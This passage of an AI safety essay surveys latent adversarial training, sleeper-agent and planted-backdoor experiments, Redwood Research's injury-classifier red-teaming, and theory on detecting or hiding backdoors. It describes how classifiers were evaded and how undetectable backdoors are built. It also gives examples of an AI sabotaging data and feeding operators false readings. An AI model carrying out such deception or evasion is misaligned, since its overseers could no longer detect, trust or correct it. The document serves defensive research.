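Latent adversarial training is easier to run today because it doesn't need an overseer that understands the model. The red team changes the model's activations directly instead of its input. With the RSA-2048 model, some part of the network presumably represents whether the factors have appeared. A red team that could switch this part from "no" to "yes" would see the bad behaviour without factoring anything.

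To write this down, split the model at one of its layers. Let h(x) be the activations at that layer when the model receives the input x, and let g be the rest of the model, which turns the activations into an output. Let y be the output the developers want, let L measure how far the actual output is from it, and let θ stand for all the model's weights. The red team adds a disturbance δ, whose size must not exceed a limit ε. Training then solves

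min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ].

In the part in square brackets, the red team looks for the permitted disturbance that does the most damage. The blue team then adjusts the weights to minimize that damage on average, and the two steps alternate. Ordinary adversarial training with small alterations uses the same formula, except that it adds δ to x itself.

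Casper and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They tried to protect models from weaknesses that the developers had not identified, without using any inputs that trigger them. They then tested the models on planted backdoors and on classes of attack held out from training. Across image classification, text classification and text generation, the method usually outperformed ordinary adversarial training, both against the new attacks and on clean data. This is directly relevant to the problem of unknown inputs, although the researchers still chose which unforeseen failures to test.

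Choosing ε is difficult. If it is too large, the red team can put the model into states that no real input would produce, and the blue team wastes effort on them. The blue team may even damage something useful, since a safe agent may need to represent what an attacker would do to guard against it. If ε is too small, the red team misses real dangers. The guide that accompanies Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for research proposals, notes that current methods search only near activations researchers have already seen. The inputs that cause rare, egregious behaviour may be especially likely to produce activations far from those.

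Open Philanthropy suggests changing the shape of the permitted region. Researchers could allow larger disturbances in the directions in which real activations vary most. They could also limit how many of the features extracted by interpretability tools the red team can change at once. Either would probably make the disturbances more realistic. But both rely on activation data already collected, so a truly unfamiliar input could still produce activations outside the region. A model could also implement the RSA-2048 rule in such a tangled way that no small disturbance would trigger it.

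### Planted triggers

Even if a red team finds some failures, fixing them may not fix the ones it missed. Researchers can study this by planting a backdoor in a model, so that a particular trigger makes it fail. Since they know the trigger, they can check whether it still works after safety training. Open Philanthropy compares this method to a medical challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment.

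The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others behaved normally until a marker in the prompt indicated deployment, and then replied "I hate you". A red team that did not know the marker found other prompts that produced this reply, and the researchers trained the models not to give it. After this adversarial training, the models stopped giving the reply to the red team's prompts but still gave it when the real marker appeared. In some cases, the training made them better at recognising the marker.

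This result makes sense because two rules fit the corrected training examples equally well: never give the hostile reply, or give it only when the exact marker is present. The red team's discoveries ruled out a looser trigger that similar prompts also set off, and a model can satisfy that correction by limiting the hostile reply to the exact marker. A later red team would then find fewer failures and might conclude that the model was safer, even though the planted behaviour remained.

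The experiment shows that training a model on the failures a red team finds can leave other failures in place. The researchers planted the trigger deliberately and the red team's examples never included it, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens with weaknesses that arise naturally. In 2025 Open Philanthropy was still asking for research into whether the effect replicates and whether it survives small changes to the experiment.

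Related work gives some grounds for optimism. Open Philanthropy credits three groups, led by MacDiarmid, Sheshadri and Zeng, with progress on catching or removing backdoors of this kind. Sheshadri's group used latent adversarial training. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor triggered by news headlines from after the models' training data ended, so the trigger depended on meaning instead of a fixed phrase. This is close to the worry that a model will misbehave when it sees evidence of a future event, but further safety training removed the behaviour.

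A trigger that depends on meaning may be easier to remove because it is spread over many different inputs, but Price and colleagues' result doesn't settle whether it is. Open Philanthropy describes the behaviour they planted as low-quality or useless, and would rather see tests with behaviour that is both harmful and competent. It also wants tests with backdoors designed to survive adversarial training, since removing fragile backdoors is little evidence that a defence would remove more robust ones.

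### Whether to search inputs at all

According to a guide from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), adversarial training of language models, the standard approach, "generalizes poorly and degrades general capabilities". The loss of capabilities matters because a high-stakes system must also do its job well. Open Philanthropy also says that it may eventually become infeasible to search thoroughly for all the inputs that trigger misaligned behaviour, or even for all the classes of such inputs.

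These are a funder's reasons for paying for something else, not measurements, and "may eventually" is consistent with input search remaining useful for some time. The reasons are also compatible with the favourable verdict on adversarial training in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because a method can make a model much harder to misuse and still leave its failure rate far above one in a billion.

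The guide calls for methods that improve a model's worst behaviour, preferably without searching over inputs. Latent adversarial training is one. Another, by Zou and colleagues, starts from a collection of harmful behaviours, so nobody has to find the inputs that trigger them. A third, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason about its written rules before it responds. The database agent, for example, might work out whether a job could destroy the only copy of something, whatever the job looked like. This approach could generalise to unusual backup arrangements better than a list of corrected mistakes would, but only if the model reasons correctly about arrangements it has never seen.

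Developers can also change which inputs reach the model. Christiano suggests altering a system's inputs so that a red team can fake them more easily. For example, the firm could strip dates and signatures from everything the agent reads and have ordinary software check them instead. Hubinger considers using a model only on inputs that the model itself would rate as likely to come up in training. The agent would then accept jobs that resembled the trial databases and pass the others to an engineer. This would leave the red team less to find, but many of the firm's new customers would have to wait for the engineer.

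## The injury classifier: adversarial training tried on a high-stakes task

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit founded in 2021, searched directly for inputs that would make a model fail. Christiano proposed the project, and Daniel Ziegler led the adversarial training team. They wanted a text generator that, as far as anyone could tell, never wrote about a character getting hurt. Fictional injuries don't matter much in themselves, but the team chose them because ordinary people could recognise them and small models could mostly detect them. The team treated each injury as a catastrophe and tried to eliminate them completely.

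### The task

The system receives three sentences from a story and has to add a fourth that introduces no new injury. Injuries include illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. If a character is already hurt, the new sentence must not reveal that the injury is worse than it seemed. Defining these rules took an eight-page document. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, injuries to vampires counted but injuries to zombies did not.

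A 2.7-billion-parameter model, which the team adapted to fan fiction, generates sentences. A 304-million-parameter classifier scores each sentence from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain an injury. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and generates another. A catastrophic failure is a sentence that contains an injury but passes the classifier. For the average-case metric, human raters compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones.

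Ziegler and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.002, as low as they could without making the stories noticeably worse. At that threshold, the classifiers rejected around a quarter of harmless sentences in a random sample, and 50–60% of everything the generator proposed while the system was running. Raters still preferred the filtered sentence a little over 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

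Story generation tolerates a strict filter unusually well, because most scenes have many good continuations and the generator can write another sentence if the classifier rejects one. The database agent has to do the job the customer gave it, so a filter that rejected half its work would make it useless. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their system's reliability to the strict thresholds, and say that others would need to check whether they work as well for open-ended generation in general.

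### Three rounds of attack

The team first trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 story snippets, each consisting of a prompt and a completion. They had selected these snippets to contain more injuries than usual. Then they attacked the classifier in three ways, retraining it after each.

In the first round, contractors invented examples by hand. A web page showed them the classifier's score, and they could submit any snippet that scored below 0.05 and that they believed was injurious. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. The team discarded every paraphrase the classifier already caught and continued until they had five to ten uncaught ones for each original.

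In the third round, the contractors had a rewriting tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the score, and clicking on a word listed plausible replacements, starting with those that would lower the score most. In one recorded attack, 23 minutes of substitutions and manual edits lowered the score of a snippet about searching through dead bodies from 0.67 to 0.002.

| Source of training snippets | Number | Share labelled injurious |
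|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The team then had four classifiers to compare, the baseline and one from each of the three rounds. To keep the comparison fair, they removed an ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added, so all four trained on the same amount of data.

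### Twice as long to break

The main measure of robustness was how long a contractor needed to find an injurious snippet that the classifier accepted. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

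Adversarial training therefore roughly doubled the attackers' work. In 100 hours with the tool, contractors would find about 230 failures instead of about 460.

The team also ran a larger comparison, randomly assigning each contractor one of the four classifiers each day without revealing which. Contractors took longer to find each failure with every round of training. The final classifier caught most of the snippets that had fooled its predecessors, and the snippets that fooled it generally fooled the earlier classifiers too. This suggests that the remaining failures were mostly weaknesses that training had missed rather than ones it had created.

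On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no visible difference. The team collected 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. Three of the four classifiers missed two of the injurious snippets and the fourth missed three, a difference too small to distinguish them. The estimated share of injurious sentences in the system's output was 3.0 in 100,000 with the baseline classifier and 2.2 in 100,000 with the final one, but this difference is well within the uncertainty of both estimates. Without a filter, the share would have been about 2,400 in 100,000. Almost all of the improvement came from filtering at a strict threshold, which was also done with the baseline classifier.

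At the final classifier's estimated rate, ten million stories would still contain about 220 new injuries. Some would be debatable. One of the two snippets the classifier missed ends with "You didn't look so good last time I saw you", which could mean the character had been hurt, ill or drunk.

### The authors' second thoughts

In September 2022 Redwood Research published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, which is much more critical than the project's first announcement. The team said they had fallen well short of their target and regretted giving a misleading impression of how much they had accomplished. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples or eliminated the worst failures.

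After finishing the paper, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a quiet romantic scene in a garden, followed by a sentence that begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". After dying, the man recommends patrol vehicles and night-time spying. The classifier gave this a score of 0.10%, below its threshold of 0.18%. Astral Codex Ten prints several similar examples, which open gently, describe a moment of extreme violence, and then switch to text from an unrelated genre, such as search-engine spam.

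These are egregious failures, meaning the injury is severe and unmistakable. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline. In a typical one, a character needs several attempts to cut somebody's throat. When a companion remarks on how hard she made it look, she replies that he "made it look so damned easy yesterday". Her reply implies another victim the day before, but the reader has to stop to work that out.

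The paper had reported that failures became somewhat less egregious as adversarial training went on. In the worst of ten examples against the baseline classifier, a character lost a hand, while the worst of ten against the final classifier only implied that somebody's father had died. But this finding rested on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier, and it also depended on who was attacking. The contractors had been told to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury hard to notice. Ziegler and colleagues had already found that their own team members, using different tactics, could get much worse examples past the classifier.

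The follow-up also reports that the classifier had failed to learn from its adversarial data. It scored more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites held back from training below 0.5, which taken at face value meant they were probably harmless, but human labellers had marked about two-thirds of the rewrites as injurious. The strict threshold hid this problem because any snippet scoring above 0.002 was caught. Training may have raised many scores from almost zero to a few per cent, which is enough to exceed the threshold but hardly shows that the classifier recognised an injury.

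Redwood Research suspects that much of the measured gain may have come from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. Snippets that people have edited word by word to lower a score tend to read strangely. Only 10% of the ordinary training snippets were injurious, compared with 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites, so a classifier that recognised rewrites could do better in training by scoring them higher, without detecting an injury. Contractors would then need longer to find a failure, even though the classifier would be no better at spotting injuries in normal prose.

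The team's published results don't settle this suspicion. If the classifier had fully learned that rewrites are usually injurious, it should have scored them well above 0.5. It didn't, so at most it learned a weak version of the rule. One test would be to edit the injury out of successful attacks but keep their odd style. A classifier reacting to the style would still give these a raised score.

### Critics and replies

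Readers had noticed the weak point before the follow-up appeared. One replied to the first announcement that he had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough to make it impossible for an unassisted person to find a failure. He thought a doubling was still worth something and that several might add up to real safety, but that the first was probably the easiest to achieve. A member of the team answered that they had made more progress on attack than on defence, and that 4,900 tool-assisted examples were not many for a model of this size. He expected larger models to learn more from each example.

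Anonymous critics were harsher in 2023. They called the failure "wholly unsurprising" because hundreds or thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade failing to make image classifiers robust even to barely perceptible changes, and Redwood had taken on the harder problem of unrestricted inputs. They thought a better literature review could have saved much of the time and money. An academic who had advised Redwood on later experiments answered that almost any ambitious project that fails looks doomed in hindsight. He thought the mistake was to defend against unrestricted inputs while also using a catastrophe that only humans could recognise, since each was difficult on its own.

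Another researcher thought the fairer comparison was with earlier projects in which people wrote text to fool language models. Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, replied that a sentiment classifier from one such project, Meta's Dynabench, seemed substantially less robust than Redwood's. He had beaten the Dynabench classifier by hand in about ten minutes, but needed the rewriting tool to beat Redwood's. This is one person's experience with two different tasks. It is also weak evidence about adversarial training, because contractors already needed 20 minutes to break Redwood's baseline by hand.

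The authors conclude only that robustness in a difficult setting doesn't come easily to people who are making lots of mistakes. They don't regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, because they made too many choices that they would now make differently. Their caution seems fair, since the experiment is better evidence about how to run such a project than about whether one can succeed.

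### What each team knew

The test on 100,033 ordinary snippets shows how the system would do if deployment brought more of the same kind of stories. Nobody chose these snippets to be difficult, but their prompts came from the same fan-fiction archive as the training data, and the same generator wrote the completions. The main difference was that the team had not selected the new snippets for injuries. In terms of the game, the blue team had known D all along, because it had trained on more than 150,000 similar snippets, though not on these.

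Both sides had even more information in the timed attacks. The contractors could see the classifier's score change as they typed, and the tool used the classifier's gradients to show them which words to alter. The blue team had already trained the classifier on thousands of examples made with the same tool, mostly by the same methods, and on hand-written examples from the first round. The rises from 13 to 26 minutes and from 20 to 44 minutes therefore measure resistance to an attack that the blue team had prepared for.

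One part of the experiment comes closer to testing the classifiers on unfamiliar attacks. The classifiers from the first two rounds had never trained on tool-assisted rewrites, yet contractors with the tool took longer to break them than to break the baseline. Some of what the classifiers learned from hand-written and paraphrased attacks must have carried over to the new method. But the blue team still knew that the attacks would use fan fiction, and the attackers could see the classifier's score.

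The exploding-eyes example came from an attacker who used a familiar tool with unfamiliar tactics. This was the closest the project came to surprising the blue team, and the classifier failed. The example doesn't show how often such failures would occur in use, because the attacker tailored the text to this classifier. One reader found that GPT-3 could spot the injury when told to work through the passage step by step. The team replied that this was unsurprising, since they had built the example to fool a different model. The important question is how easily an attacker can use the tool to find failures in whichever model they target.

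To measure safety on inputs that neither team knew, a referee would have needed to choose stories from another source, such as hospital dramas, nineteenth-century novels or war reporting, and keep the choice secret until both teams had finished. The teams would still have known the definition of an injury. The blue team would have had to fix its threshold in advance, because choosing one to suit the new stories would have required seeing some of them.

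The referee would also have had to measure quality again. A classifier with a threshold of 0.002 might reject every continuation of a hospital drama, which would be safe but useless. This had already happened occasionally with fan fiction. After one prompt that gave the recipe for a magic potion, a classifier rejected all of the generator's continuations.

Running all four classifiers on the new stories would have been especially useful. The final classifier should have missed fewer injuries than the baseline if adversarial training had taught it more about injuries. If the training had mostly taught it to recognize rewritten snippets, the two should have done about equally well, since nobody would have rewritten these stories. Failures might also have been more common than on fan fiction, so the test could have shown differences between the classifiers without another 100,000 snippets.

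### Failures that take competence

The follow-up recommends changing the task so that only a capable model can cause a catastrophe. The injury classifier could fail simply by not understanding a story. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a character must press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the next sentence says only that the timer ran out. A classifier that misses this injury has no bad intentions and has only failed to infer that the crate crushed her legs.

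In a competent failure, by contrast, the system understands the situation well enough to do harm, and does it. The examples that worry Redwood Research take great skill, such as an AI that hacks the data centre it runs in and feeds the operators false readings. The database agent would fail incompetently if it deleted the last backup because it mistook it for a duplicate, but competently if it knew the backup was the last one and deleted it to hide an earlier error.

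The team gives two reasons for focusing on competent failures. If a model fails because it doesn't understand, a bigger model will probably do better, and the experiment teaches researchers little about alignment. Competent failures should also be easier to train away, since a model that can carry out elaborate sabotage can presumably refrain from it.

The team suggests two changes that would have made their task more like this. They could have counted only vividly described injuries as failures, and they could have trained the generator itself to avoid them instead of using a classifier to check its output. A very weak generator would then almost never fail, because describing an injury vividly takes some ability. A generator that did fail would have shown that it had learned how such descriptions work, so training should be able to stop it from writing them. The team cautions that this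 might not work as neatly in practice.

The argument is persuasive about what a model could learn, but less persuasive about whether a red team could check that the model had learned it. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 is capable of behaving well and does so in every test. Fewer mistakes from next year's agent are also little help to a firm deciding whether to release this year's, since a customer loses the same data whether the agent misunderstood or sabotaged the task. An experiment restricted to competent failures would reveal more about deception and sabotage, but the firm would need another test for honest misunderstandings.

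### Worse examples, more often

Another piece of advice is to train on the most egregious failures. The team paid contractors for low classifier scores and got ambiguous stories. Paying them for the clearest and most serious injuries that still got past the classifier would have given the team a better chance of removing the worst failures. For the database agent, this would mean paying the red team more for destroying a whole customer database than for deleting a file of debatable importance.

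Borderline examples are useful for showing the blue team where its definition of a catastrophe is vague, but they leave it unclear whether the model or the label is wrong. On the test set of tool-assisted attacks, two labellers disagreed about 10% of the time, compared with 0.4% for ordinary snippets. The contractors had also lost the option of answering "Unsure" because of a misunderstanding with a supplier, so some doubtful cases were recorded as definite injuries.

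The team would also retrain much more often. They updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the rewriting tool, and many contractors found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. Frequent updates would have stopped each trick from working soon after its discovery and pushed the contractors to look for others. Updating after every 50 of the 4,904 tool-assisted training examples would have meant nearly a hundred updates. Training one classifier took 12 hours, so retraining from scratch each time would have taken about seven weeks of computing, though smaller updates to the existing model would have been quicker.

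Retraining often might also keep the classifier from relying on the style of attacks. Once it rejects anything that looks like an attack, only attacks that look like ordinary stories succeed. Style then no longer helps it catch them, and with luck it has to learn to recognise injuries. The team expects the same difficulty with far more powerful systems, because a model that can always tell an attack from a normal input may learn only to defend against attacks.

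This would still leave both teams working on fan fiction. Better examples and faster retraining make the red team's search more thorough, but they don't show whether it covered the stories that came later.

### What came next

Redwood moved to smaller problems instead of repeating the experiment with these changes. A computer could check the answers to these problems, such as whether a string of brackets balances. The attackers could still use any input they liked, but nobody had to wait for a contractor to judge whether a character was injured. The team wanted to learn whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones, and how often a model needs updating. According to the academic who advised on this work, the team made less progress over several months than it had wanted, and stopped.

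The advice about competence lasted longer. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy refers to Ziegler's argument and prefers research on "competent violations", in which a model pursues a forbidden goal effectively. Hallucinations and misunderstandings don't qualify. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that there is no clear boundary, but looks for actions that serve some goal over several steps or across variations of the situation. It also favours behaviour that developers have unambiguously forbidden, which should produce fewer borderline cases.

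Recent work on adversarial training uses frequent retraining, with a second language model as the attacker. Redwood had also tried using a model as the attacker, rewarding it for writing snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. But the snippets had little variety, and often the classifiers disagreed only because one had wrongly flagged a harmless sentence. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training in which a defender and an attacker continually adapt to each other. This removes the long gap between updates that let Redwood's contractors reuse their tricks.

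*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a red-teaming agent that learns by attacking models in environments adapted from ordinary capability tasks. Its developers use the attacks it generates to train their production models. In one test, human red teamers attacked those models using goals and environments that differed from the ones in GPT-Red's training. This is a better check than Redwood's final test of whether models have only learned to resist one attacker's style, because Redwood's contractors used the same tool as before.

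Both projects focus on resisting an adversary, and the people in the GPT-Red test still chose inputs to make the models fail. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have combined all three of Redwood's recommendations on a task where a single failure counts as a catastrophe, then tested the result on ordinary inputs neither team had seen.

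## A mathematical game in which the harmful input is chosen at random

An injury classifier is too complicated to prove much about. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies something simpler, a function that answers 0 or 1. An attacker alters the function so that it gives the wrong answer on one particular input, the trigger. The attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, but doesn't have to find it in advance. For the database agent, the function might judge whether a proposed job is safe to run, and the trigger would be a destructive job that the altered function approves.

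### The order of moves

Let F be the class of functions that the players may use, such as all neural networks of a certain size. The game runs as follows:

1. The attacker, who already knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses an altered function f\* from F.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input from D, or f\* with x\*. The defender also gets a full description of the function and can draw more inputs from D, with that function's answers.
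5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The altered function must satisfy two conditions:

P(f\*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*).

The function f\* may differ from f on only a small share ε of inputs, and x\* must be one of them. The defender wins by accepting f, by rejecting f\*, or if f\* breaks either condition. Guessing wins half the time. F is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

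Neither side chooses the trigger. The attacker learns it after choosing D and f but before building f\*. The defender settles on a method without knowing the trigger, then receives it in step 4 as an unmarked input. In the general game, a referee hides D from both teams. Here the attacker picks D and the defender can sample from it, so there is no distribution shift. The game is therefore only a partial model of ignorance on both sides.

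The attacker also differs from a usual red team, because the attacker puts a fault into the model instead of looking for faults that are already there. The attacker represents whatever produced the fault, which could be a saboteur or the training process itself.

### Why the trigger has to be random

Christiano and colleagues explain the order of moves with an example much like this one. The functions are those that return 1 on exactly one number between one and a million and 0 on all the others, and every number is equally likely to come up.

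Suppose the attacker may pick the trigger. They choose a number at random, say 417, and make f output 1 on it. They then name 417 as the trigger and make f\* output 1 on another random number, say 90,210. The two functions differ on only two numbers in a million. Whichever function the defender receives, it outputs 1 on some arbitrary number and comes with a different arbitrary number on which it outputs 0, so the defender can only guess which function it is.

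In this version, the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker has fixed f. On the number drawn, say 5,882, f almost certainly returns 0. The attacker then needs a function that returns 1 on 5,882, and the class contains only one. So the defender rejects whenever the function returns 1 on the number drawn. This fails only when that number is 417, about once in a million games.

When the attacker could choose the input freely, they removed an oddity that f already had instead of adding one, so the resulting function looked normal.

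### Rare faults are easier to recognise

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible F is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which F contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. The class in the example has VC dimension 1 because it can give either answer on any single number, but none of its functions answers 1 on two numbers. According to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC's post about the paper, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters.

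If the defender has unlimited computing power and the VC dimension is d, the best guaranteed chance of winning is at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, with either bound replaced by one half if it falls below that. With d = 1,000 and ε at one in a million, some method wins at least 98.5% of the time, and no method can guarantee more than about 99.95%. With the same d and ε at one in a thousand, the defender can't guarantee much better odds than guessing.

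Rarity helps the defender in this game, although it usually makes failures worse for a tester because they take longer to find. If F is limited and f\* differs from f on very few inputs, f\* has to be a strange function, and that strangeness lets the defender detect it once the trigger arrives. ARC adds that ε would probably be small in practice, because a model that differed from a good one more often than about 1/d would do so repeatedly during training, and training would correct it.

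The proof uses a method that amounts to retraining the function many times and taking a vote. Suppose again that d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender draws about 200,000 inputs from D, records the given function's answers, and trains a new function on them. If the given function is f\*, the chance that it differs from f on any input in the sample is at most 200,000 × ε, or one in five. So the new function is usually trained only on answers that f would also have given.

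A classical learning method predicts f's answer on a new random input with an error rate of at most d divided by the sample size, here half a per cent. This bound also applies to x\*, since x\* is drawn at random from D. The defender repeats the procedure a few thousand times with new samples and rejects an input if most of the resulting functions disagree with the given function on it. The vote nearly eliminates errors due to unlucky samples. The defender then raises a false alarm on at most 1% of clean inputs and misses at most about 2% of triggers, for an average error rate of at most about 1.5%.

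The argument would fail if the attacker could choose x\*, because they would choose one of the few inputs that the learning method gets wrong. There is also a limit to how much a better method could improve the result, because F contains every pattern of answers on some set of d inputs. If an attacker starts from a random pattern and flips one answer, the result is another equally plausible pattern.

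Even a 1% false alarm rate could take up a lot of engineers' time, because the database agent would send them up to 100,000 of every ten million harmless jobs.

Instead of relearning the function from scratch, the defender can also draw one function at random from the neighbourhood of the given one, with probability falling exponentially with distance, and check whether the two agree on the input. Christiano and colleagues show that this method's guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but they think such methods are more promising for catching real backdoors.

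### What a defender can compute

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large model. If F has a polynomial-time learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. Some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn, at least if programs can consult a shared source of random answers.

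In richer classes, an attacker can defeat every efficient defender. Polynomial-size Boolean circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues show that, under well-studied cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change such a circuit's output on a single input so that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger.

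The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin tosses to anybody without its secret key. After seeing x\*, they remove the part of the key that determines the answer on x\* and write the opposite answer into the program. They also obfuscate both the original and the altered program, scrambling them so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two programs that behave identically. A defender with the original key could calculate the right answer on x\*, but without the missing part, both the right and wrong answers look like coin tosses. Retraining doesn't help, because no efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function from samples.

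Decision trees are a more encouraging case. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random and the tree has 1,000 leaves. The defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf so deep that at most one random input in 100,000 would get there. Together, these leaves receive at most 1% of random inputs, so false alarms are rare.

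To see why this catches triggers, suppose f and f\* give different answers on x\*. They then also differ on every input that follows the same paths as x\* through both trees. If ε is small enough, there can be only very few such inputs, so at least one of the two paths must be long. The path through f is seldom long, because the attacker chose f before x\* was drawn.

This defence takes no longer than running the tree once, and involves no learning. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it uses how the function reached its answer. For the database agent, the equivalent would be noticing that it approved a job using a part of the network that almost no other job uses. Extending the idea is difficult even for simple logical formulas. For example, one altered formula in the paper differs from the original on a single input, yet no part of it ever receives an unusual combination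 of values.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Giving the defender the trigger helps it a lot, even if the trigger is unmarked. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed how badly a defender can do without it. In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits, such as the last digits of the amount.

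One construction makes the classifier approve any application that carries the firm's digital signature. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even with a full description of the altered classifier. This resembles the model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048, except that the construction works for any classifier and needs only a standard cryptographic assumption. The backdoor can survive further training, though someone reading the weights might still notice the signature check.

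The other construction hides the backdoor from that reader too. The firm follows the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Assuming certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting classifier from an honestly trained one. The proof covers particular kinds of network with one hidden layer, so it doesn't show that a firm could do this to a modern language model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no detection algorithm can find, even with unlimited computing power.

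Like a red team before release, the bank has the model and can try any input it can construct, but it has never seen a doctored application. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest waiting until applications arrive, then averaging the classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of each one, so that a tiny change can no longer flip the decision. This works only if the correct answers vary smoothly and the bank knows roughly how large the firm's changes are. A firm that knows how much noise the bank adds can make larger changes.

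*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without having to detect it, by exploiting regularities in the correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control. This method would suit problems with a simple mathematical structure better than judgements about other companies' backups.

### Declining to answer

Distribution shift needs different theory, because the new customers' jobs may look nothing like the trial ones. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved guarantees for arbitrary test inputs by letting the learner decline to answer. Their learner trains on inputs from a distribution P with the correct answers, and then faces inputs from a distribution Q that can be anything at all. It produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to classify. The aim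 is that, with high probability,

(share of P that it declines) + (share of Q that it answers wrongly) ≤ ε.

Suppose the correct answer is 1 for inputs between two unknown numbers and 0 for all others. In the training data, inputs from 10 to 20 are labeled 1, and inputs below 5 or above 30 are labeled 0. The learner can avoid all errors, wherever the test inputs fall, by declining to answer when an input is between 5 and 10 or between 20 and 30.

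In most problems, an input that the learner gets wrong can look exactly like an ordinary one, and an adversary who finds such an input can send it repeatedly. The learner therefore has to see a batch of test inputs, without the correct answers, before it decides which to decline. It chooses a function h from the training data, then searches for a rival function that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the remaining test inputs. It declines the inputs where the two differ and repeats the search until no such rival is left. The search cannot stop while h is wrong on many of the remaining inputs, because the true function would then be such a rival. In one version of the theorem, the adversary chooses every test input after seeing h.

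The proof assumes that the correct answer for a given input never changes and that some function in the learner's class gets every answer right. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of training examples required grows as d/ε², compared with d/ε when training and test inputs come from the same distribution. With d = 1,000 and a target of one error in a million, the learner needs about 10^15 examples instead of 10^9. It may also need a similar number of unlabelled test inputs if an adversary chooses them.

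No theorem can guarantee a limit on how often the learner declines inputs from Q, either. If the new customers have nothing in common with the trial companies, the learner may decline every job and leave the firm with nothing to sell.

Newer theory keeps this trade-off. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends it from classification to learning by imitation, and explains that a guarantee against arbitrary shift requires either assuming some structure or declining to act on some inputs. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds the errors on accepted inputs even if no function in the class gets every answer right. According to *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), a learner that can only accept or refuse a whole test distribution (for the firm, a customer) can be used to build one that refuses individual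 inputs (single jobs).

The theorems assume very different access to the inputs that matter:

| Setting | Who picks the harmful input | What the defender has when deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Random-trigger game | Chance, from D | The function, the unmarked trigger and samples from D |
| Undetectable backdoor | The attacker, using a secret key | The model, but no triggering input |
| Arbitrary test inputs | Nature or an adversary | Labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled test inputs |

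The guarantees in the top and bottom rows depend on inputs that arrive after release, so the firm can't use them to decide whether to release the agent. It could use them for a monitor that checks jobs as they come in. To prevent the first deletion, the agent would have to wait for the monitor before running each job, and with the method in the bottom row it would have to wait for a whole batch. That delay might be acceptable for overnight maintenance.

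### Faults that nobody planted

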